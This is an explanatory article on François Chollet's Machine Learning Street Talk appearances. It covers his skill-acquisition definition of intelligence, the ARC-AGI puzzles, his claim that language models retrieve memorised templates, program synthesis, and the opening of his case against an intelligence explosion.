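# François Chollet on Machine Learning Street Talk: intelligence, language models and AI risk

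## The episodes, Chollet's definition of intelligence and the ARC test

François Chollet is an AI researcher best known for Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and ARC-AGI, a family of puzzle tests in which a machine has to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. He left Google in late 2024 to found a research lab, Ndea, with Mike Knoop, who had earlier co-founded the automation company Zapier. The MAD Podcast's *Chasing Real AGI* (2025) also introduces the two as co-founders of the ARC Prize. The prize began in June 2024 as a competition offering more than a million dollars for open-source programs that could solve the puzzles. A nonprofit foundation now runs it; according to AI Engineer's *ARC Prize Foundation*, Chollet and Knoop sit on the board and Greg Kamradt is president. Chollet has long complained that his field measures the wrong thing. He thinks researchers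 mistake skill for intelligence and therefore overrate large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

He has made that case repeatedly on Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST), a podcast and YouTube programme that Tim Scarfe runs, with Keith Duggar as a regular co-host. It began on 24 April 2020, and Yannic Kilcher managed it with them in the early days. The hosts described it then as "quite a technical podcast", and it still is. Interviews often last two hours, and the guests include neuroscientists and philosophers as well as people who build AI systems.

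There are six known recordings with Chollet. The earliest, Machine Learning Street Talk's *#51 Francois Chollet* (2021), is a conversation of about 84 minutes, preceded by an introduction by Scarfe and followed by a debrief. The next came three and a half years later, after ChatGPT had made language models front-page news. *It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction* (2024) is Chollet's keynote at AGI-24, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which for him means a system that learns new tasks as efficiently as a person does. Two long interviews followed: *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024) and, from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, *Francois Chollet* (2025). In March 2025 he joined a panel on Machine Learning Street Talk's YouTube channel and returned with Knoop for *ARC Prize v2 Launch!* (2025).

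| Date | Recording | Length | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2021 | #51, Intelligence and Generalisation | 2 h 2 min | Interview | Definition of intelligence, limits of neural networks, intelligence explosion |
| 12 October 2024 | It's Not About Scale, It's About Abstraction | 46 min | Conference keynote | What LLMs lack, and how to supply it |
| 6 November 2024 | Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence | 2 h 43 min | Interview | Intelligence, program search, consciousness, AI safety |
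| 9 January 2025 | ARC reflections, NeurIPS 2024 | 1 h 27 min | Interview | Results of the 2024 ARC competition |
| March 2025 | Exploring Program Synthesis | 32 min | Panel with Kevin Ellis and Zenna Tavares | Why machines should search for programs |
| 24 March 2025 | ARC Prize v2 Launch! | 54 min | Interview with Mike Knoop | The second version of the test |

The audio feed of Machine Learning Street Talk has 100 episodes between 1 October 2024 and 2 November 2026, and no title after 24 March 2025 includes Chollet's name. He could still have appeared in a later video-only episode, since the panel with Ellis and Tavares went out on YouTube but never entered the audio feed. He could also have appeared before April 2021. Scarfe's notes to #51 read like an account of a first meeting, with thanks for a textbook and for Keras, but Scarfe does not say that it was one.

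Tufa AI Labs, one of the show's sponsors, is a Zurich research lab that employs people who compete on ARC. A Tufa advertisement in the notes to the November 2024 interview described MindsAI, the team then leading the ARC competition, as part of Tufa. When Scarfe interviewed Tufa's own ARC team in July 2026, the show disclosed the sponsorship in the episode's notes. This doesn't show that Tufa influenced what anyone said, but the programme is unlikely to make the strongest case against ARC, because the guest created the test, the sponsor competes on it and the host has built many episodes around it.

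### Skill and intelligence

Most of the recordings go back to *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), a long paper Chollet wrote while at Google. In it he objects to the habit of judging machines by how well they do at chosen tasks such as chess or video games. He traces the habit to Marvin Minsky, who in 1968 defined AI as the science of making machines do things that would take intelligence if people did them. Chollet sides with a different tradition, which he associates with John McCarthy, where the goal is to get machines to handle tasks nobody prepared them for.

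His reason is that a programmer can make a machine skilled at a game without making it able to learn anything else. The programmer can write the strategy into the machine or give it unlimited practice games, and either method can produce as much skill as the budget allows. Inferring intelligence from chess skill works well enough for people, because nobody is born knowing chess and a strong player must have used some general ability to learn it. A machine's skill at chess may come entirely from the intelligence of its engineers.

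In the AGI-24 keynote, Chollet compared skill to a road network and intelligence to a road-building company. A network only takes you between places that are already connected, while a company can connect new places as needed. On this view, calling a finished program intelligent confuses the road with its builder. He made the same complaint about giving human exams to language models. Examiners can fairly assume that a law student has not already seen the questions with their answers, but this is a poor assumption about a system trained on much of the internet.

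Someone who only wants to get from A to B may reply that the network is all they need. Chollet accepts this, writing that task performance is the right measure if the specified task is all you want from a system. His definition is for systems that have to cope with things their makers did not foresee.

### The formula

To make the idea precise, Chollet separates a learner from what it produces. In the training phase, an "intelligent system" repeatedly updates itself using feedback on responses to situations in a task. It then produces a "skill program", a fixed procedure for that one task, which handles new situations on its own in the evaluation phase. For example, an algorithm that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, while a trained network that plays one particular game is only a skill program.

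He then measures information using algorithmic information theory. The complexity of a string, $H(s)$, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. $H(s_1|s_2)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $s_1$ when $s_2$ is already given. Programs are strings too, so the same measure can express how much of a task's solution still has to be written, given what a system already contains. Let $Sol$ be the shortest program that reaches the required skill on a task, and $IS_0$ the system before training.

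Priors are what the system knows at the start:

$$P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol|IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a system that holds many facts about medieval law has almost no priors for chess.

Experience is the relevant, new information that arrives during training. At each step $t$ one works out how far the latest data could shorten the missing part of the solution, then adds up the steps:

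$$E = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \left( H(Sol|IS_t) - H(Sol|IS_t, data_t) \right)$$

Suppose a quick learner grasps a task after ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred. All hundred steps count toward the slow learner's total, but only the first ten count toward the quick learner's, because the next ninety give it no new information.

Generalisation difficulty is the least familiar of the quantities. Let $TrainSol$ be the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations. Then

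$$GD = \frac{H(Sol|TrainSol, IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

This is the share of the real solution that is still missing when you have both the untrained system and the shortest rule that fits the training data. (Chollet describes it in words as the share "explained" by them, but his formula gives the unexplained share, which is the one his argument requires.) He uses three points on a line to show how the shortest rule can fail on new data. The training data are −0.75, labeled "false", and 0.15, labeled "true". The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". The test point is −0.1 and its correct label is "true", so the rule gets it wrong. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

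With these in hand, the intelligence of a system over a scope of tasks is:

$$I = \underset{T \in scope}{Avg} \left[ \omega_T \cdot \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{IS,T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}} \right]$$

$T$ is a task, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and $\omega_T$ is the value that the person applying the measure puts on solving it. $C$ is a curriculum, or possible course of training, and $P_C$ is its probability (unrelated to priors, which are also written with a $P$). The sum covers only curricula that end in success, so a learner that fails half the time scores lower. In a second version, Chollet replaces the fixed threshold with the best skill the system can reach.

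Without the weights and averaging, and with skill held equal, Chollet's formula for intelligence reduces to generalisation difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. In an invented example, systems A and B reach the same skill on the same task, and the difficulty is 0.6 for both. A's priors and experience add up to 0.3, and B's to 0.6, so A scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 and B scores 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. By this measure, A is twice as intelligent on this task, even though the two perform identically. A third invented system, C, has most of the solution built in by its developer. Its priors and experience add up to 0.9, and its difficulty falls to, say, 0.1, because difficulty depends on what the system starts with. C therefore scores 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11.

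Any measurement of intelligence depends on the choice of tasks. Chollet rejects the hope of a single absolute scale for all possible minds, which he sees in Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's work on "universal intelligence". He wants to measure machines on the tasks that matter to people. He means his definition to give researchers a target, and does not claim that it is the one true definition.

### The ARC puzzles

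The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, whose first version is now called ARC-AGI-1, is his attempt at such a test. It has 1,000 puzzles: 400 for training, 400 for public evaluation and 200 that stay hidden. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured input and output grids, 3.3 pairs on average. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to construct the output from scratch, including its height and width. Grids use up to ten colours and range from one cell to 30 by 30. The original rules allow three attempts per test grid, and every cell must be correct.

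One of the puzzles in the paper contains a red object and a blue object with a gap between them. A solver might start by treating each connected patch of one colour as a single object. It would then compare an input with its output and notice that the red object has moved but kept its shape. Next it would look for a rule that gives the red object's new position in every input-output pair. The rule that red moves towards blue until they touch fits them all, while "move red three cells down" might fit only one. Finally, the solver would apply the rule to the test input and draw the whole output grid.

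Nobody has to know a word of any language to do this, or what an arrow means. What the solver does need is the idea that objects hold together, that they persist when they move, and that they stop on contact. These belong to what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the small stock of notions that humans seem to start life with. Chollet takes over four groups of them:

- objects and elementary physics;
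- agents that pursue goals;
- small numbers, with counting and simple arithmetic;
- elementary geometry and topology, such as symmetry, rotation, and being inside or outside something.

ARC's quantities stay below about ten. Chollet concedes that the goal-directed notions may not be strictly necessary, though it helps to see an input and output as the start and end of a deliberate process. The design follows from the formula. If every test-taker starts from roughly the same priors and sees the same few examples, differences in score should reflect how well each one uses those priors and examples to find a solution. The design also draws on what Chollet calls the kaleidoscope hypothesis, that apparently endless novelty comes from recombining a few basic pieces.

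The test puzzles are hidden because Chollet wants them to be new to both the system and its developers. A programmer who has seen a puzzle can write its solution into the system, and the score then measures the programmer's ability. For a similar reason, people wrote most of the puzzles by hand. If one program had generated them all, a contestant would only have to reverse-engineer that program.

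Chollet says people find the puzzles easy. In the keynote he reported that two people who checked the private test set each scored 97 to 98%, and that together they solved every puzzle. In a similar check in the 2019 paper, at least one of three "high-IQ humans" solved each task. These checks show that the puzzles can be solved, but they involve too few people to be more than weak evidence about how ordinary people would do. In 2019 Chollet himself wanted a proper human study.

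### Can anyone measure priors and experience?

A real model's priors and experience cannot be measured in the way the formula requires. Both are differences between two shortest-program lengths, and no general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for a given output. A compression method gives only an upper limit, because there may always be a shorter program, so the resulting estimates of priors and experience could be too high or too low. For ARC, the choice of programming language is a further problem. It changes the measured complexity by at most a constant, which can be ignored for long programs, but a rule like "move red until it touches blue" is short, so the choice could matter a good deal.

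What counts as a prior is also unclear. Chollet's set-up treats a system as starting each task with only its built-in knowledge. A language model has already been trained before it attempts an ARC puzzle, and by the logic of the formula everything useful it learned from its training data counts as a prior. An adult human has spent decades looking at pictures and patterns, which could count as prior knowledge or as experience. The choice doesn't change the result, because the formula adds the two together, but someone would still have to estimate the total for both the model and the human, and nobody knows how to do that for a human.

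Chollet recognises at least part of this. He calls it "generally impractical to fully quantify prior knowledge" and recommends comparing only systems whose priors are similar enough. He computes no intelligence score for any person or machine, and he lists among ARC's weaknesses that it does not quantify the generalisation difficulty of its own puzzles. He has a rougher method for games: train a system on one game, give it variants that its developers have never seen, and count how much practice it needs to reach a set standard. This measures experience directly but leaves priors to the judgement of whoever chooses the systems to compare.

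So the formula is more useful as advice on how to build a test than as a way to measure intelligence. Even as advice, it omits computing power, time and energy, which Chollet mentions as possible additions. Two systems that needed the same amount of information would get the same score even if one used a thousand times the electricity.

The definition may also be too narrow, however well one measures it. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, not a process. The other doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" comes down to efficiency in acquiring skills, though he grants that such efficiency is a sign of it. Chollet could agree with both, since he claims little for the definition in his own paper. The problem is more serious on the show, where Chollet credits language models with "near-zero intelligence",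 according to Scarfe's notes to the November 2024 interview. If that means they are poor at picking up unfamiliar skills from little information, the claim is testable. If a listener takes it as a judgment about intelligence in the everyday sense, the definition is being used for a purpose Chollet said it was not meant for.

### Would solving ARC show intelligence?

The 2021 interview took up this question directly in a chapter headed "Solve ARC == intelligent?", which begins at 1:01:31 and lasts a little over two minutes. Steve Hsu reposted the chapter list in *Francois Chollet* (2021) and summed up ARC as "Raven's Matrices for AIs", after the well-known IQ test. The notes don't include the answer. The next chapter lasts six minutes and concerns the formalism, with the remark that it is "a whitebox method".

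To apply the formula, you have to look inside a system and establish what it knew before it began. An ARC score is based only on which grids the system got right or wrong. A contestant could generate huge numbers of ARC-style puzzles and train a system on them, giving it far richer priors than core knowledge, and no one could tell from the score alone. The hidden set stops people from copying answers but not from preparing in this way. A low score can also mislead, since a system that lacks the basic notion of an object has a disadvantage unrelated to how efficiently it learns.

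In 2019 Chollet suggested that a machine with human-level results on ARC would have something like human fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and that people could then program it by showing it a handful of examples. As evidence, he noted that people's results on similar tests predict their success at many other things. But people share a great deal besides their test scores, so the correlation may not hold for a machine that reaches the same score in a different way. Chollet warns against the same mistake with chess, where people infer intelligence from skill. He called his claims "highly speculative", compared them to Allen Newell's 1973 hopes for computer chess, which were disappointed, and acknowledged that ARC might have undiscovered shortcuts.

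By his AGI-24 keynote, Chollet was saying that the benchmark was far from perfect and that language models' modest scores on it might come from memorised patterns. *ARC-AGI-2 Overview With François Chollet* (2025), a summary of another of his talks, describes the puzzles as a measure of progress towards AGI and adds that a high score does not show that a system has reached it.

The 2019 paper also outlines a test closer to its definition of intelligence. The solver could request a new input at any time, propose an answer and find out whether it was right, rather than work from a fixed set of examples. It would continue until it could solve the puzzle reliably, and its score would be the amount of feedback it needed.

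## Why Chollet says language models memorise, and what program synthesis would add

Chollet developed his argument against language models over several recordings. In April 2021 he claimed that the way neural networks in general learn suits only some kinds of problem. In late 2024 he applied this to LLMs and concluded that they mostly answer by retrieving memorised solutions. His proposed remedy hardly changed. He wants computers to search for short programs, with neural networks guiding the search. The record of the 2021 interview consists of Scarfe's notes and a list of chapters, so the details of that part of the argument come from Chollet's textbook, where he makes the same case at length.

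### Smooth curves and dense data

In Machine Learning Street Talk's notes to the 2021 episode, Scarfe reports Chollet's view that neural networks can model only continuous problems, those with a smooth manifold to learn. A manifold is a space that looks flat up close, like a curve on a page or the surface of a ball. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie on a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it.

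Chollet explains the idea with handwritten digits in "Fundamentals of ML", a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take $256^{784}$ forms, and very few of them look like digits. Those few form a connected surface. You can alter a 4 slightly and still have a 4, and you can morph any digit into any other through shapes that all look more or less like digits. A network that has learned this surface can recognise a new 4 from its position among the 4s it was trained on. Chollet calls this interpolation. It differs from averaging the pixels of two digits, which usually produces a shape that isn't a digit.

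Chollet attributes generalisation mostly to the data, and cites an experiment that anyone can repeat. If the labels on the digit images are shuffled at random, a network trained on them still memorises its training set, but it never improves on images it hasn't seen. So a network can fit almost anything, but it generalises only if the data have a structure it can pick up. The experiment doesn't show that smoothness is the only structure a network can use, so Chollet needs a separate argument for that.

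Chollet bases his argument on how networks are trained. Gradient descent adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its error, which requires the output to change smoothly as the numbers change. The result is a smooth curve in many dimensions that is reliable only where training examples lie close together. In *Future of AI*, from Deep Learning with Python, Chollet writes that a network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches to learn to land a rocket on the moon. People needed very few because they worked out the physics.

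### Problems with no smooth surface

The next premise, also from Scarfe's 2021 notes, is that neural networks are a poor fit for many "type 2" problems, which require explicit reasoning or planning. Type 1 thinking is fast intuition and pattern recognition. Chollet added that a single problem often involves both types of thinking.

Arithmetic shows the difficulty, because changing the input by one can change every digit of the answer: 4,998 + 1 is 4,999, but 4,999 + 1 is 5,000. A slightly different picture of a cat, by contrast, is still a picture of a cat. Chollet writes in Deep Learning with Python that a transformer, the type of network behind LLMs, can train on hundreds of thousands of sums and become very accurate without ever becoming exact. He thinks it estimates the answer from nearby sums and never learns the rule for carrying. Similarly, a network that has learned, with much effort,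 to sort five numbers needs retraining to sort ten, while a few lines of Python can sort a list of any length. Machine learning is better suited to perception. A programmer who tried to recognise handwritten digits without it might write thousands of lines and reach only 90% accuracy.

Chollet grants that a network can represent such a procedure by embedding a discrete program in a continuous surface, much as a polynomial with enough terms can pass through any set of points. He objects that this takes huge amounts of data and still leaves occasional errors.

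### Fetching templates

Chollet made his claim about memorisation in his AGI-24 keynote, which Machine Learning Street Talk released in October 2024. He said that LLMs store many problem-solving templates from training and map them onto whatever task they face. By memorisation he means more than reciting text. If you ask a model to explain how to sort a list in the voice of a pirate, on his account it retrieves a fact about sorting and applies a stored procedure for changing style. He thinks it can also blend procedures. A forum post, *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, quotes him describing the "program store itself" as interpolative, though he thinks this helps only with situations close to familiar ones.

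From this he hypothesised that an LLM's performance depends only on how familiar a task is, not on how complex it is. His evidence came from models of 2024 and earlier. For some months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, apparently because the internet is full of the trick question with one kilo of each. Models could decode Caesar ciphers, which shift every letter by a fixed number of places, but only for shifts common in online examples, such as three or five. Researchers had also found a "reversal curse", in which a model that had learned "A is B" could not infer "B is A", which surprised even Chollet. Small changes of wording, such as different names in a paragraph, could also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

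His textbook also includes a riddle that asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has N brothers and M sisters. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. Models usually got this right for the numbers that appear in online versions of the riddle, but soon made mistakes with other numbers.

Chollet gave 13 as a cipher shift the models couldn't handle. This is odd, because internet users have long used that shift, under the name ROT13, to hide spoilers and punchlines. If the models' success depended only on familiarity, 13 should have been one of the easy ones.

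Multiplication is also a difficult case for Chollet's view that models fail because of unfamiliarity rather than complexity. He noted that models struggled to multiply and sort numbers even after seeing millions of examples, so the tasks were very familiar. He could reply that a particular sum may be unfamiliar even when the task is not, and he does report that models add common digits more accurately than rare ones. But each extra digit in both numbers multiplies the possible sums by a hundred, so longer sums are bound to be less familiar as well as more complex, and the two explanations can no longer be separated.

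Chollet told the audience that many of the failures on his slides had probably already been fixed. Developers employ people to find bad answers and supply better ones (he guessed between 10,000 and 30,000 full-time workers), and he compared the process to whack-a-mole, because a reworded question can make the model fail again. He may well have been right about those repairs, but if every failure counts as memorisation and every later success as a patch, no result could count against him. A fair test needs problems that neither the model nor its developers have seen, and a measure of familiarity that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeded. ARC's hidden puzzles go some way towards providing unseen problems, but familiarity is hard to measure without being able to search the training data.

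### The kaleidoscope and the scale of abstraction

To explain how people cope with new situations when memorised templates aren't enough, Chollet starts from the kaleidoscope hypothesis behind ARC's design, which he set out in both the keynote and the November 2024 interview. The hypothesis is that what looks new is mostly a few old pieces rearranged, like the bits of coloured glass in a kaleidoscope. If so, an intelligent system can extract those pieces from experience, as abstractions, and recombine them when it meets something unfamiliar. The 2021 episode contained an early form of this idea. A listener's notes on that episode, *Intelligence x Generalization*, define the power to generalise as "sensitivity to abstract analogies".

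In the keynote he arranged abstraction on a scale. The lowest level is isolated facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4. The next is organised knowledge, which fills the gaps between stored facts and works fairly well near them. The third is models, by which he means short, exact procedures, such as one that adds any two numbers of any size. The fourth is the ability to produce such a model on the spot for an unfamiliar problem, which he identifies with intelligence. The highest is the ability to do this from as little information as possible, which would be AGI. He placed the LLMs of 2024 between organised knowledge and models. He said that fixing their known faults would bring them up to models, but that the next step needed new ideas and not just more scale.

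The forum poster objects to this last move. Chollet had compared a clever child with a mediocre one who knows more, and the poster asks why the two should differ in kind, suggesting that GPT-4 may be the mediocre child and GPT-6 the clever one. The question has some force because Chollet himself insists that abstraction comes in degrees. To keep his conclusion, he has to show that no amount of curve fitting can reach one particular step on that scale.

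Chollet distinguishes two ways of forming an abstraction. *Value-centric* abstraction is based on how similar things are. After seeing enough beetles in the garden, you group the similar ones and remember a rough prototype of each group, which you can use to guess whether a new beetle bites. *Program-centric* abstraction is based on exactly matching structure. A programmer who notices that two functions perform the same steps on different data can replace both with one general function, however different they look, and needs only those two cases to do it.

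Chollet associates value-centric abstraction with perception and intuition, and program-centric abstraction with reasoning and planning. He considers transformers excellent at the first and badly suited to the second. People use both at once. A chess player, for example, calculates a few lines move by move, but chooses which moves to calculate using intuition from thousands of earlier games.

### Searching for programs

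Chollet suggests program synthesis as the missing half. It starts with a small language of operations, which for ARC puzzles might include mirroring a grid, recolouring an object and sliding an object until it touches another. A search procedure combines operations into candidate programs, runs each one on the example inputs, and discards any that gives a wrong output. A program that passes every example then runs on the test input. In the puzzle with the red and blue objects, checking against the examples would eliminate "move red three cells down".

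| | Deep learning | Program synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Result | A smooth function with many adjustable numbers | A program made of discrete operations |
| Method | Gradient descent | Search through combinations |
| Feedback | A graded measure of error | Pass or fail |
| Examples needed | Enough to cover the problem densely | Often two or three |
| Main obstacle | Getting enough data | Too many possible programs |

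Program synthesis can work from a few examples partly because whoever chooses the operations has already decided which rules are easy to express. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, that choice counts as prior knowledge. Several programs may also fit the same examples. The usual choice is the shortest, but it can still be the wrong one. The November 2024 interview has a chapter on program search and Occam's razor.

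The obstacle in the last row of the table is combinatorial explosion. With ten operations, there are $10^6$ (one million) possible six-step programs and $10^{12}$ (one trillion) possible twelve-step programs. Real languages have many more than ten operations, and most operations also need settings, such as which object to move and in which direction.

Suppose a neural network uses the examples to select the three most promising operations at each step, and the search tries only those. The six-step search shrinks to $3^6 = 729$ programs, but it can no longer find the answer if the network drops a necessary operation. If the right operation is among the three 90% of the time at each step, and the steps are independent, the correct program remains in the search only about 53% of the time. The number of programs also still grows exponentially with the number of steps, reaching 531,441 at twelve.

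### Two ways of joining the methods

Using a network as a guide in this way is one of the two combinations Chollet proposed in the keynote. He compared it to drawing a metro map. Finding a route by checking every sequence of stations is slow, but with a map, you can draw a line from start to finish and check only the routes near it. A network could learn a similar map of possible programs. This works only if programs that are close together on the map solve similar problems, and Chollet conceded that program space is very irregular. Scarfe was also cautious in his 2021 notes, describing the search space as interpolative "to some extent".

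The other combination places a network inside the program to handle perception. The network could turn a camera image or a grid of coloured cells into a list of objects, which discrete operations would then process. Chollet's textbook cites Waymo's self-driving cars, in which neural networks keep an engineered 3D model of the surroundings up to date. Engineers still write the discrete parts of such systems by hand. Chollet wants future systems to learn those parts as well, and to save useful routines in a shared library so that systems don't have to solve the same problem again.

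One of Chollet's examples of guided search used an LLM as the guide. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs for each ARC puzzle, used a separate check to find the ones that worked, and ran further rounds to improve those that came close. This makes it harder to say what the language model lacks. The search would have been hopeless unless GPT-4o proposed roughly suitable programs for puzzles it had not seen, which is more than one expects from a store of fixed templates. Chollet can still credit the search and the checking with adapting to the new puzzle.

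By the January 2025 interview, titled *Francois Chollet*, the 2024 ARC competition had given Chollet two working approaches to compare, which the episode's chapters call induction and transduction. *Induction* means inferring a program from the examples and running it on the test input. *Transduction* means predicting the output grid directly, without stating a rule. Contestants using transduction often relied on test-time training, which adjusts some of a network's internal numbers using the examples from the puzzle being solved.

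An induced program can be tested on the examples before anyone trusts its answer, while a directly predicted grid can't be checked this way. But some puzzles depend on a visual impression that is easy to recognise and tedious to put into code. The chapter list covers this difference between perceptual and algorithmic tasks, then the case for combining the approaches. Combining them fits Chollet's view that most problems mix both types of thinking. However, networks that never wrote a program were solving puzzles built to require abstraction, which complicates his emphasis on program search.

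### Is it really interpolation?

Six months after the 2021 episode, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) challenged the use of "interpolation", the word at the centre of the argument. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, they used a strict geometrical definition based on the convex hull of the training points, which is the space a rubber sheet would enclose if it were stretched tightly around them. A new point inside the hull counts as interpolation, and one outside it counts as extrapolation.

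In many dimensions, nearly every new point falls outside the convex hull of the training data. For points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions, interpolation becomes likely only with about $2^{d/2}/d$ samples. That is roughly 11 trillion at 100 dimensions, and even a tiny image of a digit has 784 dimensions. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had already drawn the same conclusion from the same definition. Since neural networks still do well on new images, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that extrapolation is normal and that whether a network is interpolating or extrapolating is a poor guide to how well it generalises.

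They anticipated the reply that interpolation happens in the network's internal representation and not among raw pixels. They picked at random some of the 512 numbers that a trained network uses to represent each photograph. With ten of these numbers, 90% of new photographs in the large ImageNet collection fell inside the hull, but with thirty, 1% did. Scarfe and his co-hosts interviewed LeCun and Balestriero, and according to the notes from Machine Learning Street Talk, the discussion "completely changed how we think about neural networks".

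Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) answered on Chollet's behalf in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. When two points sit on the rim of a wheel, the points between them along the rim all lie off the straight line that joins the two. The convex-hull definition therefore counts them as extrapolation, even though they are in between when measured along the rim. Both papers accept this geometry but disagree about which space to measure in.

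Bonnasse-Gahot trained small networks to classify digits and simple photographs, then compressed the 128 numbers in each network's last hidden layer to the fewest that kept the same accuracy. Eight were enough, and sometimes four. In that compressed space, most test images did lie inside the hull of the training images. However, closeness to a training example predicted a correct answer better than being inside the hull did. This is similar to what Chollet means by local generalisation.

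The 2021 objection refutes the claim that networks interpolate in the strict sense, but Chollet's looser claim survives for small image classifiers. Neither paper tested a large language model. The looser claim also has a problem that the geometry can't resolve. A network learns its own surface, and a good one may place two problems close together even if they look entirely different to us. Saying that a network "only generalises to nearby cases" therefore doesn't limit it much unless someone specifies, independently of the network, how far away a case is.

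### Writing out the steps

The other objection concerns discrete procedures. The chapter list that Steve Hsu reposted in *Francois Chollet* has an entry on why neural networks are not Turing machines, the idealised computers that can keep working for as long as a problem requires. One pass through a transformer is a fixed series of operations, but a language model can write down an intermediate result and use it in later passes.

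Adding 4,357 and 8,936 by estimating the total in one go is the kind of task Chollet says networks do badly. If the model works by columns instead, it writes 7 + 6 = 13, puts down 3 and carries 1; then 5 + 3 + 1 = 9; then 3 + 9 = 12, so it puts down 2 and carries 1; then 4 + 8 + 1 = 13, which gives 13,293. Each column involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible cases, and training data can easily cover them all. The network needs only dense examples of each step, which it then repeats column by column.

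Chollet allows for something like this in Deep Learning with Python. He writes that recurrent networks, which apply the same transformation in a loop, are slightly less limited than networks that apply it once. His two reservations are that people wrote the loop in by hand and that the network passes information from step to step as points in a continuous space. The second doesn't apply to a model that writes its steps down, because written digits are discrete symbols.

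The strong claim that networks cannot carry out discrete procedures is therefore wrong, but the complaint that they do so unreliably still holds. A model that gets 99.9% of columns right would complete a thousand-column sum without error only about 37% of the time, whereas a correct program would always get it right.

Chollet can also ask where the procedure came from. Column addition is in school textbooks, so a model that uses it may just have retrieved a longer template. On an unfamiliar problem, the model has to find the steps itself, perhaps by trying several lines of reasoning and dropping those that fail. Chollet counts such a search as test-time adaptation, in the same family as program synthesis, and the January 2025 interview has a chapter on OpenAI's o1 model as a generator of programs in natural language. On that reading, a language model that searches through its own reasoning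 is already doing a version of the program synthesis he had been asking for, in English instead of code.

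## Chollet's case against an intelligence explosion and near-term AI doom

Chollet was arguing against runaway AI years before ChatGPT existed. His website lists a 2012 essay, *The Singularity Is Not Coming*, and one from November 2017, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. So his lack of alarm can't rest only on his low opinion of language models. He has made three claims: AGI is not close, AI will not improve itself explosively, and intelligence is not dangerous in itself. None of them implies the others. For example, AGI could arrive soon and then improve slowly, and a system that never improves itself could still do a great deal of damage.

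### How far off AGI is

Chollet has changed his mind about how close AGI is. In a 2019 interview, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he said that human-level intelligence was not very close, though he saw no reason why people wouldn't achieve it at some point. By the time of his March 2026 interview, Y Combinator's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, he expected AGI by about 2030.

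Chollet is still looking for a different route to AGI. The Y Combinator chapters cover Ndea's plan to replace neural networks with compact symbolic programs, and one is about whether AGI could fit in 10,000 lines of code. He has also blamed the success of language models for delaying AGI. *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, October 2026) repeated his older remark that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years".

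A post by toby on the Effective Altruism Forum, about Chollet's 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, raised the possibility that there is more to fear if language models are a dead end. If AGI needs only larger language models, the supply of chips and data limits how fast it can come. If it needs one missing idea, the world may already have more than enough chips and data, and AGI could follow soon after someone has the idea. An AGI program of 10,000 lines would also be easy to copy.

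In the comments on toby's post, an AGI sceptic argued that much of the case for AI safety work assumes that developers will reach AGI by scaling up present methods. Another commenter conceded that this was truer than he would like, but replied that people such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener had warned about AI long before those methods existed, and that their arguments were still sound. Chollet's doubts, if correct, would weaken forecasts based on scaling but not the older arguments.

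A system could also transform the world without being AGI as Chollet defines it. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, uses the name PASTA for any AI system, or collection of systems, that can automate scientific and technological progress. No single part of the collection would have to learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as a person. The sceptic in the same discussion doubted that this makes progress easier to automate, because research is itself open-ended and creative. Whether AI can do research matters even more for an intelligence explosion, where the research is on AI itself.

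### Why Chollet doubts an explosion

As the philosopher David Thorstad describes the intelligence explosion hypothesis, artificial agents gain the ability to improve their own intelligence, their intelligence then grows at an accelerating rate, and they soon become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. According to the chapter list in *Francois Chollet*, the 2021 MLST episode spent about fifteen minutes on the subject, including a short chapter on bottlenecks in large organisations. The list gives only titles, but Chollet had already made his argument against an intelligence explosion in his 2017 essay and to Fridman.

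Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay almost line by line in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He also coined the term "seed AI" for a system that could start an intelligence explosion. He set out to test Chollet's arguments, not to prove that an explosion would happen.

Chollet starts from the premise that intelligence belongs to a whole situation, not to a brain alone. A human brain in an octopus's body might never learn to use its limbs, and children who grow up outside human culture don't develop human intelligence. He also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats random chance across all possible problems. On this view, improving only the brain is like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the whole factory to produce more.

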